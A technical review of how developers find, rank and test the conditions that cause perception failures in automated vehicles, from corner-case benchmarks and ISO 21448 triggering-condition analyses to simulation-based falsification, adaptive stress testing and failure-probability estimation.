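In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 1,500 street scenes with 5,937 object-level corner cases from three existing data sets. Each object had to block the car's path or be about to do so, and had to belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one. For the largest part of the collection, they used lidar to find nearby objects, removed those that an existing detector recognised, and checked the rest by hand. This partly answers the objection that people choose what counts as difficult, because the selection depended partly on what the detector missed.

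The best detector reached an *average recall* of 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on the data set it came from. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the predicted box must fit the object. Under the loosest requirement, the detector found 23.2% of the objects.

These scores measure performance on rare events less well than they seem to. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the common ones, and many detectors were not trained to report them. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are not rare on real roads. Much of the poor result therefore reflects the choice of training classes, which looks more like an insufficiency of specification than a limit of the technology. For common classes, the same detector's average recall was 27.5%.

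Li and colleagues also tested their lidar-based selection method as a detector, on a part of CODA they assembled without using the method. Under the test's loosest requirement, it found 64% of large objects, while a standard camera detector found 29%. This supports Salay and Czarnecki's argument for detecting obstacles without first deciding what they are.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases* (2024) introduced CODA-LM, a benchmark that uses driving corner cases to test models that answer questions about images. The models must describe the important objects in a scene, explain a particular object and suggest how to drive. According to *RAC3* (2024), the benchmark has 9,768 images, 500 of them for the final test.

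Recent papers report scores on different scales. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) reports overall scores of 77.7 out of 100 for a model fine-tuned for the benchmark and 75.4 for a general model with an add-on. *Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reports scores for its own model that appear to be out of 10: 7.25 for explaining particular objects, 5.62 for driving suggestions and 5.18 for describing whole scenes. The whole-scene score was the best among the models compared. If the tasks are comparable, the model is better at explaining an object that somebody has pointed out than at finding the important objects itself, which it would have to do on the road.

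Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, studied corner cases at the scenario level rather than in single objects. Their benchmark, DashBench, contains 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories, including collisions and other unusual events. They tested 25 language models that accept video. GPT-5 had the highest score, 46.5%, for explaining what was unusual or dangerous. Another language model judged an answer correct only if it matched the reference description on the cause, the road users responsible and the timing. GPT-5 scored 31.2% when asked only for a detailed description, with no mention of danger.

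GPT-5 did far better, scoring 97.8%, on a yes-or-no question about whether a clip showed an unusual or dangerous event. But every clip in the benchmark shows a corner case, so a program that always answered yes would score 100%. The written explanations are better evidence, and they often left out the hazard or described vehicles that weren't there. Models fine-tuned for driving had no consistent advantage, and showing the models only the frames with the corner case helped little. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

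A score for explanations also can't be converted into a rate of hazardous behaviour. If a car's model describes a loose tyre as a dog, the benchmark would count the description as wrong even if the car brakes in time.

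## How analysts list and rank triggering conditions

Sensor catalogues and lists of corner cases give an analyst hundreds of potential triggering conditions, many of which are irrelevant to a given vehicle. For example, dark paint reflects little laser light, but this does not affect a car without lidar. The analyst has to select the conditions that apply, add any that the lists omit, and decide which to test first.

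### Starting from the operating conditions

Analysts can start by describing the conditions the system is designed for and then changing them. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) do this for the emergency brake of a driverless test robot with a lidar at each corner. Their ODD is a dry one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They take the changes from a database they built from an annex of ISO 21448 and a British standard. Its categories become progressively more specific, for instance from environmental conditions to weather, snow and heavy snow.

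For each change, the analysts discuss with developers whether it affects the sensors, the software that finds objects, the decision to brake or the brakes. They then rate how severe the result would be (S0 to S3) and how often the robot would meet the condition (E1 to E4).

| Condition | Effect | Hazard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow (visibility under 500 m, over 5 mm of precipitation per hour) | Lidar range falls below the distance to the object | Collision | S2, E1 |
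| Heavy fog (visibility under 200 m) | Lidar reports fog as objects | Needless braking | S1, E2 |
| Heavy rain (over 7.6 mm per hour) | Wet road lengthens the braking distance | Collision | S2, E1 |

Analysts can't rank the conditions from these ratings alone. Snow is rated more severe than fog but less frequent, and because the ratings give only an order, not amounts, multiplying severity by frequency would not show which risk is greater.

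The rain entry also needs a calculation before anyone can test it. At 50 km/h, the robot's formula has it start reacting about 40 metres before the object. That distance allows for one second of reaction time, during which the robot might still be accelerating, and then braking at 5 m/s². A robot at constant speed has some margin, and would hit the object only if the wet road reduced its braking to below about 3.7 m/s². A tester therefore needs to know how slippery the road is, which the rainfall rate alone doesn't determine.

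Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, carried out a much larger analysis for the US highway safety agency. They studied a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives itself on motorways using cameras and radar. They identified four hazards, including leaving the lane and moving into an occupied one. They then listed 59 potential triggering events from limits of the sensors, algorithms and other parts of the system, 22 from foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures. ("Triggering events" is the 2019 specification's term.)

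Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables to help analysts think of such events. Of these, 31 are permanent features of a region, such as the type of road, and 45 are permanent local features, such as curves and bridges. Another 84 are temporary conditions of normal driving, such as rain, and 50 are unusual events, such as a driver ignoring a sign. Many of the variables come from the coding manuals of the US database of fatal crashes.

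The crash codes included some events that a list of sensor problems might omit. One is a driver swerving. When lane markings disappear, the chauffeur may follow the car ahead, so it could follow a swerving car out of its lane. To prevent this, the system could compare that car's path with nearby landmarks. Another is a crosswind, which a camera can't detect, but the system could detect that the car is drifting from its planned path.

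However, crash codes are based on decades of crashes by human drivers, so they can miss conditions that affect only automated perception. Interference from another car's radar, for example, has no effect on a human driver, so there was no reason to include it in the codes. Becker and colleagues also did not run tests or simulations, so all 81 events remain "potential" in ISO's sense.

They found some of the events through *system-theoretic process analysis*, in which analysts model a system as control loops and look for situations where a command would be unsafe. ISO 21448 mentions this method as an option. According to *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, it gives no systematic guidance on specifying the operating conditions, so an analyst still needs a list like the ones above.

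### Crossing properties with stages of perception

*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, Tongji University, Shanghai, 2022) describes a way to generate triggering conditions that is meant to rely less on an expert's memory. It uses two *ontologies*, which are structured vocabularies of things, their properties and the relations between them.

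The first ontology covers the car's surroundings. The car must correctly perceive "interactive entities", such as pedestrians and vehicles, and should ignore "disturbing entities", such as leaves and litter. "Environmental modifications", such as rain and sunlight, change the whole scene. Each entry has properties. A vehicle's properties include its surface material, colour, visible shape and speed. The relations describe when one thing hides, covers, carries or resembles another, such as a traffic barrel in front of a pedestrian's legs.

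The second ontology divides perception into stages. For a lidar, the sensing stages are the transmission, propagation, reflection and reception of the laser pulse. The recognition stages include extracting features from the data, classifying the object and tracking it. A camera has only one sensing stage, receiving light, followed by the same recognition stages.

The analyst builds a matrix of one thing's properties against the stages of perception, and marks in each cell how the worst plausible value of the property affects that stage. For an obstacle such as a cardboard box, the worst surface material reflects almost no laser light. Xing and colleagues give this three minus signs, the strongest mark, for its effect on the strength of the echo, and one for its effect on the number of echoes. Because of the strong mark, the analyst lists a box of poorly reflecting material on the road as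 a potential triggering condition. The analyst also considers combining each condition with a distant target, because distance makes most of them worse. The analyst then rates the probability of the worst case from E1 to E4 and the criticality of the resulting insufficiency from C1 to C4, with 4 the highest in both.

Assuming the worst case stops an analyst from dismissing a property because its usual values are harmless. But it also adds extreme cases to the list, so the ranking depends heavily on the probability rating. Xing and colleagues describe their ranking as qualitative and say a more reliable one would need data from field tests.

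### Twenty conditions on a road sweeper

Xing and colleagues applied the method to a Level 3 road sweeper with one camera for recognising pedestrians and cyclists and two lidars for other obstacles and kerbs. The sweeper didn't combine the data from the two kinds of sensor. The researchers derived 87 potential triggering conditions from seven things in its surroundings: pedestrians, movable obstacles, roadside structures, leaves, litter, light and rain. They chose 20 that they called typical and staged them on a campus road.

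| Result | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar; a dark cloth over the kerb, or a thin rod |
| Risky behaviour after wrong classification | 6 | Low sun behind a pedestrian; leaves on the camera; pedestrian on a skateboard, squatting, with legs behind traffic barrels, or with legs and torso behind signs |
| Hesitant braking | 5 | Water droplets on the camera; pedestrian under an umbrella, sitting, with torso behind a sign, or with legs behind barrels that match their clothes |
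| Unintended behaviour without hazard | 2 | Billboard showing a person; pile of rubbish |
| No effect reported | 5 | Street lamp behind a pedestrian; leaves on the lidar; thin box; poorly reflecting box; thin rod, or the cloth |

In the six risky cases, the camera software failed to recognise the pedestrian. The lidar still detected something, but the sweeper treated it as a stationary obstacle and tried to steer around it instead of stopping. This could cause a collision if the pedestrian moved. The sweeper also kept driving when leaves covered part of the camera, because it had no effective way to check whether the camera was working.

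The rod and the cloth appear twice in the table because the paper contradicts itself. In its list of tests, the cloth test has the same number as one of the near-collisions, but the discussion of that test describes a rod that the lidar missed. The text also calls the two near-collisions "collisions" and adds them to the six risky cases to get nine, although the abstract gives the correct total of eight.

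When pedestrians stood behind barrels, the sweeper behaved dangerously if their clothes didn't match the barrels but only hesitated if they did, which is odd because matching clothes should make pedestrians harder to recognise. Each condition has only one reported outcome, so some of the outcomes may be due to chance.

Under ISO's definition, the billboard and the rubbish are not triggering conditions, since neither led to hazardous behaviour. That leaves at most 13 of the 20. This share is still high enough to show that the method can find real problems, but it can't be extrapolated to the 67 untested conditions, because the researchers did not choose the 20 at random. They claim that the method identifies conditions more completely than expertise alone, but they didn't compare its list with one that experts wrote without it. An experienced tester might well have thought of several of the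 conditions, such as an umbrella in front of a face.

### Returning surprising scenes to the experts

Tests like these can confirm a condition on the list but are unlikely to reveal a missing one. Researchers at Bosch use recorded data and a *Bayesian network* to look for omissions. The network is a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it influences. Each factor has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the factors that point to it.

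In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021), two experts drew such a network for a lidar system. In it, weather affects road conditions and light, which in turn affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something hides the object) and truncation (part of the object lies outside the field of view) affect whether the system misses the object. The probabilities come from counting cases in recorded data. If 200 vehicles in the data were largely hidden but otherwise easy to detect, and the system missed 60 of them, the probability of a miss for that combination is 0.30.

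Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, use this network to find scenes it explains poorly. They learn the tables from 80% of the data and apply them to the rest. For each object, they look up how probable the actual outcome was, then calculate what share of the training objects had an outcome at least as improbable. If this share, the *p-value*, is below 5%, they count the object as surprising. They flag a scene if more than 5% of its objects are surprising. For example, the network may predict almost no chance of the lidar missing a fully visible car. If the lidar does miss one in a scene with ten vehicles, that miss alone makes 10% of the objects surprising, so the scene goes back to the experts.

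The method flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine. The experts studied 62 scenes flagged for surprising misses. In 33, they saw a possible condition that was not in the network, and they attributed the other 29 to chance. Their suggestions included dense traffic and unusual vehicle dimensions (20 scenes each), labelling errors (8) and cars loaded on a trailer (5). Labelling errors aren't triggering conditions, but finding them is useful because they distort the miss rate.

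Adee and colleagues then added some of these suggestions to the network, relearned its tables and counted the flagged scenes. They also tried removing truncation. A successful change should leave fewer scenes unexplained.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
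| Traffic density influences reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Urban or highway setting influences misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) influences misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer influences misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The urban result was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 highway points and only 863 urban ones. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the whole data set at about 20,000 instances, which doesn't match.) The same two experts' opinions shaped the network, the suggestions and the verdicts, so a second team might have reached different conclusions. The researchers could test only factors that already had labels, which excluded cars on trailers. They also assume that the training data contain no rare scenes of the kind they hope to find, though they acknowledge that splitting the data at random makes this unlikely.

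A fall in flagged scenes means the network fits the data better, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the new condition is. Traffic density could explain many surprising misses of cars three lanes away and still rank below a rare condition that hides a stopped lorry ahead.

### When a correlation suggests the wrong remedy

Traffic density might also accompany the misses without causing them. Adee and colleagues warn that a third factor missing from the network could be responsible. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues use invented data for a camera to show that this difference matters when a developer chooses a remedy.

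In their example, the weather affects both how bright objects look and how often the detector misses them. The detector misses 5.5% of objects overall. Bright objects have a lower miss rate, so an engineer might decide to brighten the images. But most bright objects appear in sunshine, when detection is easier anyway. To separate the two effects, the engineer needs two different averages over the weather w:

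P(miss | bright) = Σ P(miss | bright, w) · P(w | bright)

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(miss | bright, w) · P(w)

The first gives the miss rate among objects that happen to be bright, 82.5% of which are in sunshine. The second gives the rate if someone made every object bright, whatever the weather, in which case only 60% are in sunshine. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The probabilities that Gansch and colleagues provide give these results:

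| Brightness | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

High brightness ranks best in the first column and worst in the second. In Gansch and colleagues' model, a filter that shifts images towards high brightness raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while one that shifts them towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

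The differences are small and do not come from a real detector, so the example proves only that the correlational remedy can make things worse. The causal calculation also depends on the diagram being correct. If an unrecorded factor, such as dirt on the lens, affected both brightness and misses, averaging over the weather would not remove its influence.

### Fault trees and dependent conditions

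Safety engineers more often use a *fault tree*, which breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of basic events that can cause it. ISO 21448 recommends an adapted version called a cause tree. To calculate the probability of the unwanted event, engineers usually assume that the basic events are independent.

Gansch and colleagues compare a fault tree with a causal network for an invented system with two sensors. In the fault tree, the first sensor is impaired if the object is small (20% probability) or heavily occluded (10%), so it is impaired for 28% of objects. It misses 5% of those, or 1.4% of all objects. The second sensor is impaired only if traffic is dense (40%) and the object is far away (30%), so it is impaired for 12% of objects. It misses 7% of those, or 0.84% of all objects. If the system misses an object only when both sensors do, it misses 0.014 × 0.0084 of all objects,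 or about 1 in 8,500.

But dense traffic also causes occlusion, so it affects both sensors. The causal network can represent this dependence, while a tree with independent basic events can't. This changes how the conditions rank on one measure of importance, which is how strongly the system's miss rate responds to a small change in a condition's probability. Occlusion ranks third of the four conditions in the tree and first in the network. Some smaller differences arise because the network allows uncertainty in how the sensors behave and how their outputs combine, while the tree uses strict "and" and "or" rules.

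A developer can also use the network to estimate how much removing a condition would help. In the constructed data, the system misses 2.49 times fewer objects in scenes without occlusion than it does overall. Part of that difference comes from the lighter traffic in those scenes. Eliminating occlusion without changing the traffic would reduce misses by a factor of only 1.97.

Herd, Kreutz and Trapp (2025) propose an alternative to both methods in *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees*. Their cause trees use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the rain is heavy" can be partly true. They use the trees to find critical paths where engineers could intervene, and demonstrate the method on a running example.

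### Testing combinations

Analysts who rank conditions one at a time can overlook the worst combinations. In the two-sensor example, heavy occlusion makes the system miss 3.95 times as many objects as no occlusion. Dense traffic makes it miss 8.13 times as many as light traffic, counting only the effect on the second sensor. Together, the two conditions increase misses about 32-fold, the product of the two factors, because each condition disables a different sensor.

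Analysts can rarely test every combination of factors. Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one test a minute, running them all would take about two years.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues add only one condition at a time in their first round, which makes the cause of a failure easy to identify. With the same ten factors, this takes 31 tests: one under normal conditions and one for each factor's three other levels. None of these tests would reveal that occlusion and dense traffic are much worse together.

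*Pairwise coverage* requires every level of each factor to occur at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations in total. A single test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only when dark clothing, a wet road and oncoming headlights occur together. Three factors with four levels each have 64 combinations, so 30 tests cover fewer than half of them. Even a test that includes a dangerous combination may not reveal the problem, because a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians under that combination will still detect the pedestrian in four out of five encounters.

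Tests can also reach high coverage and still reveal very little. If each of the 210 variables in the highway-chauffeur study were either present or absent, 11 tests could in theory cover every combination of any two variables. For example, one test could leave out all the variables, and each of the other ten could include 126 of them. No road could produce a scene with those 126 conditions, and if such a test failed, nobody could tell which condition caused the failure.

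Analysts can make better use of the ranking by testing three-way combinations of the most important factors and pairs of the rest, leaving out impossible scenes, and repeating the tests in which failure would be most dangerous. The share of tests that the car passes is still not an estimate of risk, because rare combinations appear far more often in the tests than on the road.

### The completeness objection

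None of these methods can prove that a list is complete. The industry experts Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely to find all the unknown hazardous scenarios. Becker and colleagues accept this. They present their variables as a brainstorming aid that others can extend, and advise against using them as a checklist.

Xing and colleagues' matrix offers a limited kind of completeness. It has a fixed number of cells, so a reviewer can check whether the analyst considered every listed property at every stage of perception. This makes careless omissions easier to find than in a brainstorming session. But the matrix does not cover properties missing from the ontology. The ontology would probably not have included the guitar that made a network detect a person in a picture of a monkey, because a guitar neither interferes with the camera nor looks like a person.

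Adee and colleagues consider stopping when the experts are satisfied and the number of surprising scenes falls below a set limit. They concede the network could still be wrong, for example if an unrecorded factor causes the misses that the network links to traffic density. They think knowledge of how the world works can partly solve this problem, and that repeated rounds of data and expert review will improve the list even if it is never finished.

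Repetition does help. The experts had not included cars on trailers in their original network, and suggested them only after seeing the flagged scenes. But the method could find this condition only because Bosch's test car happened to drive near some cars on trailers.

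## Searching simulations for perception-induced failures

In a simulation, a developer can place a car on a trailer ahead of the test car and vary its distance, its colour and the weather, instead of waiting for a test car to pass one on a real road. They can't simulate every combination, so they need a way to choose which ones to run. *Falsification* is a search for a scenario in which the system violates a stated safety requirement. Most methods use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one.

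### Turning a safety requirement into a number

Let x be a list of scenario parameters and X the set of values they may take. The simulator runs the scenario and calculates a *robustness* value ρ(x), which is positive if the car met the requirement with some margin and negative if the car violated it. The search tries to minimise ρ(x) over X and can stop as soon as it finds a negative value.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, to express requirements. The notation has fixed rules for calculating ρ. "Always" takes the smallest value during the run, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. For the requirement "the distance to the obstacle is always greater than zero", ρ is therefore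 the smallest distance during the run.

Take the car from the earlier stopping-distance example, which needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A pedestrian steps into its path d metres ahead and stands still. The fog has an extinction coefficient of β per metre, and the detector reports the pedestrian only if at least 20% of the close-up contrast remains. By the contrast formula, this is the case within 1.61/β metres. Robustness is the distance at which the detector first reports the pedestrian, minus the distance the car needs:

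ρ(β, d) = min(d, 1.61/β) − 23

In practice, a simulator would produce this value. With the formula, a simple search that changes one parameter at a time is easy to check by hand:

| Step | β (per metre) | d (metres) | First report (metres) | ρ (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 60 | 40 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 50 | 40 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 50 | 27 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 50 | 20 | −3 |

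In the last step, visibility is about 49 metres and the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Step 2 has no effect because fog, not the pedestrian's position, limits detection at that point. In flat areas like this, the results give no information about which direction to search next.

The search could also have reached −3 by moving the pedestrian to 20 metres away in clear air. No detector could have prevented that collision, so it is not evidence of a perception failure.

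### Search methods and their weaknesses

*Random search* draws each scenario independently. It makes no assumptions about how ρ varies, but it's slow when failures are rare. If a failure occurs only when three parameters each fall in a particular tenth of their range, random search needs 1,000 simulations on average to find one.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts ρ for untested scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search then simulates a scenario where ρ is probably low or the prediction is very uncertain. This reduces the number of simulations, which helps when each one is slow to run. But the model usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar values of ρ, which may be false for a brittle detector, and the method works poorly when scenarios have many parameters.

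*Evolutionary search* keeps the scenarios with the lowest ρ, then combines and randomly changes them. It handles sudden jumps in ρ better, but it can need thousands of simulations, and the surviving scenarios may end up nearly identical.

The *cross-entropy method* draws, say, 1,000 scenarios from a probability distribution, keeps the 100 with the lowest ρ, fits the distribution to those and repeats. If a detector misses pedestrians at the far left and far right of the image, a single bell curve fitted to both groups peaks in the middle, where the detector works. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) warns that the method may fail when failures form several separate groups or the scenario has many parameters. It adds that falsification methods in general tend to converge on one kind of failure. A developer who fixes that failure therefore has to search again for others.

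### Separating the car from the network

The search becomes far harder if x includes the camera image, because an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour channels can take 256^1,800,000 values. Dreossi and colleagues avoid searching this space directly by analysing the vehicle and the network separately, a method they call *compositional falsification*.

The method first simulates the vehicle with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Scenarios that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second form the *region of uncertainty*, because these are the only ones where the network's answer can determine whether the car crashes. In the fog example, this region includes scenarios where a pedestrian steps out more than 23 metres ahead, but not the one at 20 metres, where a collision is unavoidable.

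Next, they generate pictures that correspond to this region and look for ones that the real network gets wrong. The pictures vary only in the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Finally, they run the complete system with the misclassified pictures to see which errors lead to a violation.

They tried this on a simulated vehicle with an emergency braking system, approaching a stationary car. Radar measured the distance within 30 metres, and beyond that an image classifier was supposed to warn the system. The classifier, an early deep network called AlexNet, often missed cars in the middle of the road.

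| Speed (mph) | Distance (metres) | Obstacle's position | Classifier | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Middle | Misses it | −24.60 |
| 28 | 50 | Middle | Misses it | 9.93 |
| 27 | 45 | Middle | Misses it | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | Side | Recognises it | 9.09 |

The second row shows a harmless error. The last two rows differ only in the obstacle's sideways position, which is good evidence that the classifier's error caused the collision. But a car with the brakes from the fog example needs only about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph, well within the radar's range, so the collision in the first row also suggests that the simulated braking controller was weak. A distance of −24.60 metres presumably means the simulated car kept moving after the impact, so large negative values don't measure how severe a crash is.

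Another network, Inception-v3, misclassified one image in the middle of a cluster that it otherwise classified correctly. A smooth statistical model could easily overlook such an isolated error. The error made no difference in this case because the obstacle was less than 5 metres away and the system was relying on radar.

The method depends on someone choosing the right image properties to vary. A search over position, distance and brightness won't find errors caused by a certain pattern on a coat.

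### Adaptive stress testing

The searches so far fix every parameter before the simulation starts, but a perception failure may develop over many frames. *Adaptive stress testing* chooses a new disturbance at each time step and looks for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. Researchers formulate this as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. The state s describes the simulated system at one moment, including what the perception software currently estimates. The action a is a disturbance, such as removing certain lidar points, and p(a) is its probability. The reward is

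- 0 if the system has failed,
- log p(a) if the simulation continues,
- −α if it ends without a failure, where α is a large number.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that causes a failure earns the highest total reward. Suppose three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each cause a collision. Their logarithms add up to −6.9. Another sequence, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, also causes a collision but scores higher, at −4.8. If α were only 5, an uneventful simulation could score higher than the first collision, and the search might end without finding a failure.

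*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to test a car's decisions at a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and it needed fewer simulations.

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied adaptive stress testing to perception. They took 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and added simulated rain to the lidar data. The rain removed some points, shifted others and created false reflections. For each scene, a tree search with up to 2,000 iterations controlled the rain. The tested system combined three standard programs that detect vehicles, track them and predict their paths.

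Tracking failed if the software lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. Prediction failed if the five most confident predictions all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. Delecki and colleagues ignored failures that also occurred without rain.

| Method | Rain (mm per hour) | Scenes with a failure | Lidar points removed from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 20–40 | 51.2% | 0.041% |
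| Random search | 20–40 | 25.1% | 0.047% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5–15 | 31.7% | 0.027% |
| Random search | 5–15 | 22.1% | 0.031% |
| Adversarial attack | None | 69.1% | 8.1% |

The adversarial attack removes the points that matter most to the detector, whether or not weather could remove them. It found failures in the most scenes, but Delecki and colleagues consider such disturbances unlikely in the real world. The shares for simulated rain are so small that most of the failures in rain probably involved only shifted points or false reflections, with no points lost from the vehicle.

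Every failure in the table was a tracking failure. When the researchers counted only prediction failures, stress testing found them in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%, both in the lighter rain, while the attack found none. In one scene, a car in the next lane pulled away straight ahead at a traffic light, but the rain made it appear to turn into the test car's path. A self-driving car might have braked hard in response, but the recorded scenes couldn't show this because nothing in them reacts to the software's output. In ISO's terms, the rain therefore remains a potential triggering condition. The 51.2% is the share of scenes in which a determined search found at least one failure, not the share of rainy drives in which tracking fails.

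### Sampling errors instead of rendering images

Rendering realistic sensor data takes a lot of computing power, and the network then has to process all of it. A *perception error model* skips both steps. It takes the true list of objects W from the simulator and adds errors E that resemble those of the real system:

PEM(W) = W + E

For instance, the model might delete a pedestrian from the list or move a car by a metre. According to *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022), developers can build such models from engineering knowledge, real data or simulated data.

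The model also has to reproduce how errors follow one another. In the earlier example with dark clothing, consecutive misses were common because some pedestrians were harder to detect than others. Misses can also occur consecutively when all pedestrians are equally easy to detect.

Suppose a detector runs at ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. The chance of a miss is 90% in the frame after a miss and 1.1% in the frame after a detection. The chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 26, compared with 1 in 10 billion if the misses were independent. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in that second.

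In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this effect with Apollo, an open-source driving program. In their simulations, a car followed another vehicle while an error model made that vehicle disappear from the object list for varying periods. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates did not reduce them further. The length of the longest gap in detection affected collisions much more than the detection rate did.

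Short, frequent errors can be worse in other situations. In another test, the software detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but often treated them as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict that the pedestrian would cross its path and failed to brake. The situation and the planning software therefore determine which pattern of errors is dangerous.

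In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) later fitted error models to real data. They ran the nuScenes recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with human annotations. The fitted errors depended on each object's direction, its distance and how much of it was hidden. They then ran 500 simulations for each combination of three sensor sets and three scenarios. The car came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with only the front camera, but in none with lidar alone or all the sensors. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors kept the car from recognising the coming collision.

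These models can't reproduce every perception failure. They never create objects that aren't there, so they couldn't simulate a car braking for a road sign. Because the annotations come only twice a second, the models probably also miss shorter gaps in detection. The recordings total less than six hours, and an insufficiency that never appeared in that time isn't in the model. An error model can therefore reveal new situations in which known errors are dangerous, but a developer still has to run the real network to discover new errors.

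### From one failure to a probability

A failure found by any of these methods shows that the system can fail, but not how often it will. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes the tasks of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

In *importance sampling*, the developer simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then weights each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the scenario's probability in traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulations. The estimated probability of failure is the sum of the weights of all failed simulations divided by the total number of simulations.

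Suppose one in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians happens in dense fog, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20% of those encounters and never in any others. The probability of a collision is then 0.0002 per encounter. In 10,000 random simulations, a developer would see about two collisions, and the standard error of the estimated probability would be about 70% of the estimate.

Instead, the developer runs 1,000 simulations and puts half of them in fog. Each foggy simulation has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of them end in a collision, so the estimate is (100 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.0002. Its standard error is about 10% of its value, even though the developer has run only a tenth as many simulations.

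This precision can be misleading. Suppose the car also hits one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air, for an unknown reason. The true probability is now about 0.0003, but there is a 95% chance that none of the 500 clear-air simulations will show such a collision. In that case, the estimate misses a third of the risk, yet its calculated error is still small. If one such collision does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 0.0022, seven times the true value.

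In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) combine importance sampling with a perception error model for a camera-based emergency brake. Their method learns during the search which errors to simulate more often. They report accurate failure probabilities from a manageable number of simulations, but find that the choice of safety metric affects how well the method learns to sample probable failures. Any such estimate also depends on p(x). If dense fog is twice as common as the developer assumed, the probability in the example doubles.

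### Generating failures and scenarios

*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings together methods for validating autonomous systems in one mathematical framework. MIT Press plans to publish the textbook around 10 November 2026, but a free PDF was already available in 2025 (JuliaCon, 2025).

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) generates the disturbances with a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step. The method simulates the generated disturbances, ranks them, and retrains the model on those with the lowest robustness. Each round brings the samples closer to failure. This resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures.

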